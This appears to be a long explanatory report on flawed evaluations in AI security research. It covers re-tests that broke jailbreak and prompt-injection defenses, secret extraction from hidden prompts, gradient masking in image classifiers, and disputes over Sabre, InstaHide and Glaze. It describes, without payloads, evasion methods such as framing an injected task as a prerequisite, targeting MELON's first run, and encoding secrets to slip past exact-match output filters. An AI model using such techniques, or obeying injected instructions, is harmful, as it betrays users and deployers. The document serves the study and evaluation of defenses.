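The team also looked for signs of actual leakage by giving seven models, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and claude-3-5-haiku-20241022, the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This weakens the 27 "likely present" labels for data leakage, since reviewers could apply that label just because a dataset was public before a model's training ended. But a model can learn from text without being able to reproduce it, so the probe doesn't rule leakage out.

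The experiment on *model ambiguity* tested whether the exact model version affects results. The team repeated a hate speech detection method from a paper that identified its model only as "GPT-4". The method caught 82% of the hateful posts with gpt-4-0613 but only 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview. This comparison is a little unfair, because the team's next test lists the second model under GPT-4 Turbo. In that test, which is cleaner, the team gave models a secret to protect and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 16.1% of the time against gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, so a paper that names its model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could honestly report either figure.

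People often compress open models by storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory, and this also affected the results. One distributor's copies of CodeLlama 7B leaked the secret in 58% to 70% of attempts when compressed and in 19% when uncompressed. Copies from another source, Ollama, leaked it in 14% to 19% of attempts under moderate compression, so compression alone can't explain the difference.

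The other two experiments provide weaker evidence about whether published results are wrong. For *context truncation*, the team found that about half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could take in at most 512 tokens. Such a model may never receive the faulty line, but the team did not measure how much this reduces performance. For *model collapse*, the team trained a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, on its own output for ten generations, and the output became steadily stranger by the standard of the original model. This is much more extreme than training once on some synthetic data.

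### Why a flaw is not a false result

If the paper on the invented filter from the first section identified the tested model only as "GPT-4", reviewers would flag it for model ambiguity, the most common pitfall in the study, but the reported 1% attack success rate could still be accurate. Model ambiguity accounts for 62 of the roughly 260 cases that the reviewers flagged, so a large part of them concern missing information rather than mistaken findings.

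A count of pitfalls can also miss a serious flaw. Suppose the filter paper had named the exact model version and avoided the other eight pitfalls. The filter might still fail against the first attacker who studied it, and the count would not reflect this weakness because testing only with static attacks is not one of the nine pitfalls. Arp and colleagues did look for something close to this under the heading of threat models. The count therefore depends heavily on which list the reviewers use.

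A paper that contains a mistake may still reach a correct conclusion. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers from three general machine learning venues. Depending on the venue, between 23.8% and 36.0% of the papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. Judging by the checker's results, most papers with mistakes had only minor ones.

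Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, tested results in one part of the field, where researchers use language models to confirm that software has a particular vulnerability. Chen found 104 papers on this, including preprints, and could access code or data for 59. Of 18 that Chen tried to run, ten worked as supplied and one more worked after a small repair.

Chen then examined one benchmark of 102 cases, each meant to reproduce a known vulnerability. In 58 of them, the script named a different vulnerability than its folder did. The benchmark counts a case as a success when the script produces a signal such as a crash. If the vulnerability causes the signal, it should disappear after the official fix is installed. The signal remained in 20 of the 30 cases where Chen could check this. One script crashed OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by passing it an empty value, which also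 crashed the fixed version. Seven of 19 cases also signaled success on harmless input.

Rerunning these scripts would have produced the same "success" that the benchmark reported. The two-thirds figure comes from a single benchmark, and Chen calls the results exploratory, so it is not an error rate for the field. It may also be too high, because Chen notes that for some cases the old software sources contained no fix, so the supposedly repaired version may still have been vulnerable.

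Research on AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a web browser) is even harder to rerun. The same model with the same prompt can behave differently if its memory or the replies from its tools have changed, and few people can recreate a web service as it was a year ago. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 experimental ones in detail, only seven of which tested a defense. Baek and colleagues required all 22 to have released code, prompts, data or evaluation scripts, so the review can't be used to estimate how common such releases are. They recorded what each team had released but did not treat a release as evidence that the results were reproducible.

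### The missing figure

Nearly all of these numbers describe papers that had passed peer review at good conferences. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, the University of Florida's cybersecurity institute, describes a follow-up that extends the work of Olszewski and colleagues to over 2,000 papers, but these also come from conferences. Chen's search included preprints, but they are mixed in with published papers. Preprints as a group are probably worse, since they include papers that reviewers would reject. But the gap might be small, because many conference papers began as preprints and reviewers let many pitfalls through.

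To settle how common errors are, independent teams would need to test the main claims of a random sample of AI security preprints, by rules fixed in advance, and report the share that are false. Ideally, someone would do the same for peer-reviewed papers from the same period. No one appears to have reported such a figure. The field also has no agreed measure of reproducibility, as Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. To test their automated reviewing tool, they had to use the papers that Arp's and Olszewski's teams had labeled by hand.

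A random sample of about 100 claims would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points. The main obstacle has been labor, but AI agents are reducing the amount required. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face ran a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to re-test papers from ICML, a general machine learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of them and at least one false or contested claim in 23%.

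That figure is closer to what we need than anything available for security, but it isn't reliable enough to use as an estimate for the field. Participants picked their own papers, and under the rules of Hugging Face (2026) they earned full points for confirming or refuting a claim and none for an unclear result, which gave them a reason to reach a verdict. Different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the refutations were themselves wrong. A similar exercise on security preprints would need people to resolve such conflicts and, for papers that propose a defense, participants who can invent a new attack.

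## Why do published defenses fail when they are tested again?

Published defenses usually fail a second test because the second team designs its attacks for the particular defense, and the first team mostly didn't. In October 2025, for example, researchers broke all twelve language model defenses they re-tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The original figures may well have been accurate, but they covered only the attacks the first teams had tried.

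### A measured success rate is a minimum

An attack success rate can't include attacks that nobody ran. Suppose a threat model allows a set of attacks A, usually far too many to list, and the testers run a smaller set T. They count a request as broken if any attack in T works on it. Every attack in T is also in A, so

ASR(T) ≤ ASR(A)

If the judge is accurate, the measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what a permitted attacker could achieve. Trying more attacks can raise the ASR but can't lower it. Robustness is the share of requests that stay unbroken, or 1 − ASR, so a reported robustness figure is an upper bound. For the invented filter from the first section, the 1% meant that an attacker could get *at least* one of the 100 requests through.

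The same defense can fail much more often when it is attacked differently. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues used 240 harmful requests to attack a version of Llama 3 8B that carried a defense called DERTA. The best of six automated attacks succeeded on 35.0% of the requests. At least one of the six succeeded on 68.3%, and people who could chat with the model over several turns succeeded on 87.9%.

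A defense can be evaluated by running attacks against it or by proving mathematically that no permitted attack can succeed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) contrasts these approaches and warns that weak attacks may give a useless bound on robustness. Its example is defensive distillation, a method of training image classifiers. The method had withstood the best attacks of its time, but three new attacks succeeded on 100% of the images.

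Static tests give especially weak bounds. Testers normally take their attacks from earlier papers, where they were tuned against older models or other defenses. The new defense's developers may have trained it on the same attacks, or kept adjusting it until those attacks stopped working. A real attacker would also adjust the attacks to get past the new defense.

Testing a defense on a huge number of inputs doesn't help much if nobody searches for the ones that make it fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who studies the system might find one directly.

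### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The same pattern appeared earlier in research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker with full access to the classifier can calculate its gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make its answer worse. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

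Now suppose a defense first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the attack can no longer use the gradient to find them. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and it makes a defense look stronger than it is in any test that relies on gradients.

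In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found ways to attack defenses that hide the gradient. When a defense rounded the values in a picture, they ran it normally to get the classifier's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. The result is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack, because the rounded picture is close to the original. When a defense altered pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed warning signs that researchers can check for in their own defenses. For example, an attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if it succeeds less than 100% of the time, it isn't working properly.

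The team applied these methods to all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access and came without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The team broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's own threat model. Because the team tested every such defense, seven out of nine is closer to a real failure rate than most figures in this literature, where testers choose what to attack. Later accounts tend to overstate the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, reports that the team circumvented all seven and omits that one break was partial.

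A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had defeated ten methods for detecting altered pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time with only about 10% more alteration. Against such tailored attacks, five of the ten methods gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

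Authors responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined. Many authors had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own, so it was no longer adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the count isn't a failure rate, but they chose them before they knew the results.

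Carlini took part in all three re-tests, so they are not independent. This matters less than it would for a survey, because the teams published attack code that anyone can run.

One approach in the 2018 re-test, adversarial training, held up. In this method, developers attack the classifier throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims of the main paper on the method, though its classifier labeled only 47% of the attacked pictures correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the method still held up as of May 2026, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Defenses with a mathematical guarantee also hold up, typically for changes too small for a person to notice.

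### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models then forgot these lessons. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient attacks** adapt the method from image classifiers to text, where it works less reliably.
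- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People** wrote attacks by hand in a contest.

All four methods repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. For each defense, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to work.

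Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The team tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated office assistant reads messages or other data containing planted instructions. The benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

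Spotlighting did little to produce the 1% figure, though. The figure appears to come from tests on MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 already trained to ignore injected instructions. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against this model in only 5% of scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios without Spotlighting and 28% with it. The search attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios on both models when Spotlighting was on.

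The successful attacks often presented the attacker's task as something the model had to finish before it could do what the user asked. Reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model is already carrying out the attacker's task as a step toward fulfilling that request.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant still completed, and the last column covers only the scenarios where the search attack eventually succeeded.

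| Defense | What it does | Tasks completed | Fixed attack ASR | Search attack ASR | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside material | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
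| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted the search attack best, but with it running, the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A filter that blocks much legitimate material will also block some attacks, so PIGuard might lose part of its resistance if someone tuned it for everyday use.

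The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt. It succeeded in 100% of cases against both Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. Data Sentinel uses a hidden key to check whether a text has hijacked the model. The attackers still got the model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

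The results for GPT-5 Mini are more mixed. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defense, so a team could have truthfully reported an ASR of 0% for a filter that did nothing. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, but in only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which doesn't fit the drop to 47% with Spotlighting. That drop looks too large to be chance, though they expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

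A smaller study by a separate team, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025), had reached a similar conclusion. The team tested eight defenses, and attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 50% of the time. Ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time against an undefended assistant built on Vicuna 7B, and the team's version of adversarial training cut this to 12% before the attack was tailored. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks but only 1% of the tailored ones, or 10% with an assistant built on Llama 3 8B. These were small, old models, and the attackers had full access to their internals, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial systems. But the two teams shared no authors, and both defeated a Protect AI detector and the sandwich method.

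### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest that drew over 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, saw how the assistant responded and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. According to the team, participants beat every challenge.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them could work on a scenario, while the search attack had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

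When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON, but those few were enough for attackers to break the scenario.

In the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, people outperformed automated attacks by a larger margin. Against a defense called LAT, people succeeded on 75.4% of requests, compared with 10.0% for six automated attacks combined. Against another, RR, the rates were 51.7% and 8.3%. For a third, CYGNET, the reported success rate of automated attacks was 0%, but people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET was therefore safer than RR by the automated tests but easier for people to break. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated results, partly because people could use several turns of conversation and the automated attacks could use only one.

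*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This figure is only a lower bound on the models' vulnerability, because replayed attacks are static, even if creative people wrote them. It therefore doesn't establish that attacks written by people were losing their force by autumn 2026.

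### Stronger attackers and larger budgets

To get a better bound, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 AI agents as the attacker. The agents worked in pairs, posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far. Each could test up to 20 candidate texts per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The 100 scenarios were new, and in each the attacker's goal was an action unrelated to the user's request but not necessarily harmful, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user only wanted to book a tutor.

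For each attacker and number of queries, the table gives the share of scenarios in which a model resisted every attempt. Kurakin and colleagues published these results in November 2026.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
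| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Someone could truthfully report that Gemini 4 Argon resists 100%, 87% or 66% of prompt injection scenarios. A reader can't compare any of these figures with another model's without knowing the number of queries and the name of the attacker. Such a figure can also become outdated just because better models become available as attackers.

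Even 66% is only an upper bound, because the attackers showed no sign of slowing down. They broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the remaining 170. With so few scenarios, the apparent speed-up could be chance.

The study may also understate how robust a finished product would be. For the results in the table, Google DeepMind switched off the separate protections that surround its models in real products. And a model may follow a harmless injected instruction but refuse a dangerous one. The 66% therefore describes how well the model by itself ignores irrelevant instructions. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested, which included none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

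A defense that survives a few hundred attacks can still fail in a much longer campaign. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an adaptive program try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. They scored leaks from 0 to 1 and counted 0.9 as critical. After 250 attacks, the worst leak past a sandwich defense scored 0.05. After about 2,770, the score jumped to 0.95. Four other defenses leaked at the critical level after 390 to 2,470 attacks.

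Deep and colleagues warn that a test with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may overestimate a defense. That minimum is too low, because two of the five defenses in their own results lasted more than 240 rounds before they broke.

### Do defenses at least make attacks more expensive?

A defense doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, since most attackers will give up if an attack takes enough effort. But it does have to increase that effort by a meaningful amount.

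The add-on defenses in the October 2025 study mostly did not make attacks much harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defense. A program can easily send 46 queries. The medians leave out scenarios in which no attack succeeded, so they make PIGuard look somewhat easier to beat than it was.

Choosing a different model seems to hinder attackers more. The strongest attacker in the November 2026 study broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97% of scenarios within 150 queries and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. Deep and colleagues also found a large difference between undefended models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which contained all three secrets. But each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Claude's result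 may reflect weaker attacks or refusals to attack, and not only a better defense.

How much the extra effort matters depends on the attacker's situation. A company can block an account after a few dozen suspicious messages, and someone who plants instructions on a web page may get only one chance with each visitor. But an attacker can often practice on a private account and then use the finished text against everyone, which spreads the effort of finding it over all the victims.

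Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They object to calling a defense secure if someone could break it with, say, a day of computing on ordinary hardware. Authors who want credit for making attacks harder could report how many queries, hours or dollars a capable attacker needed to break the defense.

### Did the testers follow the rules?

Another reply is that the testers used attacks that the defense never promised to withstand. Carlini and colleagues accept that if a paper claims protection against changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes doesn't refute the claim, though it may be worth publishing. The three re-tests of image classifiers largely stayed within the limits the defenses had stated.

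Papers on language model defenses often don't say clearly which attacks the defense should stop, so it is harder to judge whether a later test was fair. When Nasr and colleagues searched for ways past the filters, they let the attacking program see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not get. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A team that had claimed only to stop attackers who can't see these scores and have a few tries could fairly say that the results don't refute its claim.

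Knowing how the defense works helped attackers against MELON, one of the twelve defenses, but most attacks succeeded without that knowledge. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a neutral request to summarize the material, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action in both runs. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON and 76% without it.

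Another reason to give the attacker that knowledge is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in security that a system should stay secure even if its design is public, because designs leak. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to depend on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

The objection is strongest against Li and colleagues, whose human attackers could hold long conversations. Their results would not technically refute a defense that claimed to stop only attacks made in a single message. But people normally exchange several messages with a chatbot, so such a claim would be of little use to a company that runs one.

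### Designs that held

Not every defense fails, and the count of twelve out of twelve leaves out three designs that would probably have passed. Nasr and colleagues skipped Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these designs, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material, so instructions planted in that material can't add an action to the plan.

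These designs work for a limited range of tasks. An assistant can plan ahead when asked to find Tuesday's meeting and email the participants, but not when asked to do whatever a colleague's latest message requests, because that plan depends on the message. Planted text could presumably still distort what the assistant writes, even if it can't change which actions the assistant takes.

Some evidence also supports combining several defenses. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, re-tested the author's own open-source detectors, which few authors do. Attacks tailored to one detector cut its detection rate from 19 out of 20 to zero. In another test, the full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks that had evaded a second detector. But Munirathinam had designed those attacks to evade only that detector, so they were static attacks against the full set. Twenty cases are also too few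 to rule out a miss rate above 10%.

The most striking success is the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested in April 2026. It is ordinary code that compares each model reply with the hidden instructions and blocks any reply that repeats part of them. The authors report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, or 30,000 in total. The smaller figure may cover only the three runs in which the filter worked alone.

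The filter blocked exact copies of the hidden text, including the three secrets, and an attacker can't get around an exact-match block with clever wording. If a company can list the strings that must never leave its system, the filter is a cheap and sensible precaution. It only inspects replies, so it would not stop a planted instruction from making an assistant delete a file or send an email.

The filter also wouldn't catch a secret that the model had encoded, spelled out letter by letter or described in other words. The test couldn't detect such leaks either, because the scoring program looked for the same kind of exact match as the filter. This comes close to the extreme case that Rando and colleagues describe, a defense with a built-in judge. Deep and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their plans for future work, but they still credit the filter with a perfect record in their conclusion.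 Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security tests for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's services.

The scoring also weakened the attack. The attacking program kept the attempts with the highest leak scores and developed them further. An encoded secret would have passed the filter but scored zero, so the program would have counted a successful leak as a failure. Although the attack was adaptive, it couldn't develop the most obvious way around this defense.

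Deep and colleagues also combined all their defenses except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1, below the 0.3 that a single secret would have scored. By the paper's own measure, this combination protected the secrets too, although the authors write that only output filtering held. A fairer comparison would count encoded and reworded secrets as leaks and let the attacking program learn from them.

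## How are disputes over a broken defense settled?

When a critic breaks a published defense, nobody has the job of deciding who is right. The critic and the authors argue by email, in preprints and on blogs until one side gives in or both stop. In disputes over three defenses, Sabre, InstaHide and Glaze, the two sides could usually agree about a test once both had run it, but they rarely agreed about what the authors had claimed the defense would do. In a fourth dispute, over a testing platform called DEEPSEC, the people doing the re-testing had made the mistakes.

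Nicholas Carlini, who worked at Google for most of this period, was among the critics in all four cases and took part in several of the large re-tests of defenses. The cases may therefore reflect his way of arguing more than the field's habits.

### Sabre

Diallo and Patras (2024), in *Sabre*, proposed a filter that cleans up a picture before a classifier labels it. They meant it to work even against attackers who know everything about the model. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reports that Diallo and Patras claimed to cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted *Sabre* for May 2024.

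Some of the results Diallo and Patras reported were impossible, as Carlini (2024) explains in the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to half of its range can turn every picture solid gray. On MNIST, a large set of pictures of the ten handwritten digits, no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time, but Diallo and Patras reported over 60%. They replied that the point was sound in theory but didn't guarantee that any attack would find such changes. This reply is weak because an attacker can turn a picture gray without searching for the right changes.

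The cause was a bug in the test. The attack software calculated its gradient as if the filter did nothing, a trick that Athalye and colleagues had used against defenses that hide their gradients. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, so the trick only made the attack's gradient less accurate. Carlini fixed the bug by editing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both datasets.

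Diallo and Patras accepted that result. They then released code with a new component that rounded the pixel values. They said it had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out of the paper because it was not an important detail. Carlini also broke this version and the next two.

| Version of the code | What the authors changed | Carlini's change to the test | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 |
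|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | – | Removed the gradient trick | 0% |
| Second version | Added rounding | Put the trick back, around the rounding step | 0% |
| Late May 2024 | Changed about 300 lines, with a different rounding step | Ignored the rounding while searching for an attack | 0% |
| 4 June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of the search | 4% |

In the second version, the authors tried to give the rounding step a usable gradient, but it pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so the attack software moved away from the images it was looking for. On MNIST, where this version turned every pixel black or white, Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But a 2017 paper had reported 13% for that step alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have added nothing.

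Getting the code took longer than the breaks themselves. When Diallo and Patras said that the second version still needed an adjustment for CIFAR-10, Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and then asked the conference chairs for help, without success. Carlini went public on 6 May. The paper stayed on the program, and Diallo presented it later that month.

In June, Diallo and Patras dropped the rounding component and said that the code without it matched their original experiments. They had earlier insisted that rounding was a necessary part they had left out by accident. Carlini points out that these claims can't both be true. The June code also scored 100% under the paper's own attack, where the paper reports 93%, so it probably wasn't the code that produced the published figures.

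Carlini sent the authors a list of altered pictures that fooled the June version and tried several times to get them to check it, without success. The public exchange ended there, leaving the dispute over the later versions unresolved, although the two sides had used shared evidence to settle the question of the original code. It is unclear whether the published paper was ever corrected.

### InstaHide

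InstaHide was a scheme for training a model on private pictures, such as medical scans, without revealing them. A team at Princeton presented it at ICML in 2020. To disguise a picture, the scheme blends it with another private picture and several public ones, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels:

encoding = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the private pictures, the p's are public ones, and the λ's are random weights that sum to 1. The symbol σ stands for a random +1 or −1 at each pixel, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The team conjectured that extracting much information about the private pictures would take about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public pictures. With a million public pictures and k = 6, that would be 10²⁴.

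Four months after presenting the InstaHide scheme, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) released 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures in *InstaHide Challenge* and invited people to recover the originals. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered recognizable versions of all 100 in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*

The attackers first took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private picture, and used it to sort the encodings into 100 groups. Each private picture appears in about 100 encodings, mixed with different pictures each time, so the attackers could look for the one picture that best fit all the encodings in its group without identifying the public pictures mixed in.

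A separate attack exploited the predictable random number generator that the team had used for the sign flips. Huang and colleagues list it on the challenge's scoreboard with a note that it relies on an implementation bug and isn't fundamental to InstaHide. The note is fair, but the main attack doesn't need the bug. The scoreboard lists scores of 0.90 for the main attack and 0.98 for the bug-based one, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

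The team replied that it had never meant InstaHide to be mission-critical encryption, and that the attack was not yet cost-effective. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called this moving the goalposts, because the paper had included no such limit. Carlini also estimated that anyone could rent the necessary computing power for less than $20. People could still disagree about what counts as cost-effective, but that price would be unlikely to deter someone who wanted a hospital's scans.

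Some of the team's other replies were stronger. The attack needs many encodings of each picture, and the team said the critics had agreed that it would probably fail if a user made only about ten. The team also argued that a single encoding should be completely secure, but Carlini and colleagues reconstructed pictures from single encodings, though only when the attacker had the exact set of public pictures.

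In early December 2020, about a month after the attack came out, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000. Carlini complained that the team hadn't withdrawn its entry. Two days later he added a correction, noting that the team had told the committee about the attack and the committee gave the award anyway. The university's announcement, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020), doesn't mention the attack. It quotes Zhao Song, one of the inventors, as saying that security depends on how quickly someone can break a system and what happens then.

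Carlini submitted the bug-based solution on 8 November and saw it on the scoreboard on 6 December, which settled the challenge. The two sides never reached a joint answer on whether InstaHide is private, because the claim changed. In slides from Princeton University (2020), the InstaHide team grants that the attack "raises some doubts" and applies its conjecture to an attacker who sees only gradients, as in federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and shares only the resulting model updates.

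The team's later paper, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), encourages users to combine several defenses. In one of its experiments, combining InstaHide with another method made the recovered pictures almost unrecognizable but reduced accuracy by about 7%. This claim is reasonable, and much smaller than the one that had won the prize.

### Glaze

Sabre and InstaHide were research prototypes, but artists use Glaze. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The University of Chicago team reported a success rate of over 92% under typical conditions and 85% against deliberate countermeasures, according to VentureBeat. The original paper, *Glaze* (2023), told artists that the tool was not a permanent solution. *Light in the darkness* (2025), from Research in Germany, puts downloads of Glaze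 and its sister tool NightShade at more than 8.8 million.

An early challenge to Glaze came from IMPRESS, a method for removing the changes Glaze makes to images. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the critics' code and found that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't already famous. They also objected that the critics had scored the results with software instead of people.

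Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tried to answer both objections. They imitated five historical and five contemporary artists and asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of imitations, one made from protected art and the other from unprotected art. People would prefer the imitation made from protected art about 50% of the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

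Even without any attempt to get around Glaze, people preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The difference probably came from small details of how each team trained the generator, which artists can't control. When Hönig and colleagues first cleaned the pictures with ordinary image tools, a method they call noisy upscaling, the median preference rose to 40%. The method worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists.

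Using ordinary people instead of artists as judges probably made Glaze look somewhat worse. A volunteer who can't tell two styles apart will pick at random, which pushes the result toward 50%. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most they approached didn't want to join a study that might expose the tool's limits. They argue that ordinary people's opinions matter anyway, since they buy art.

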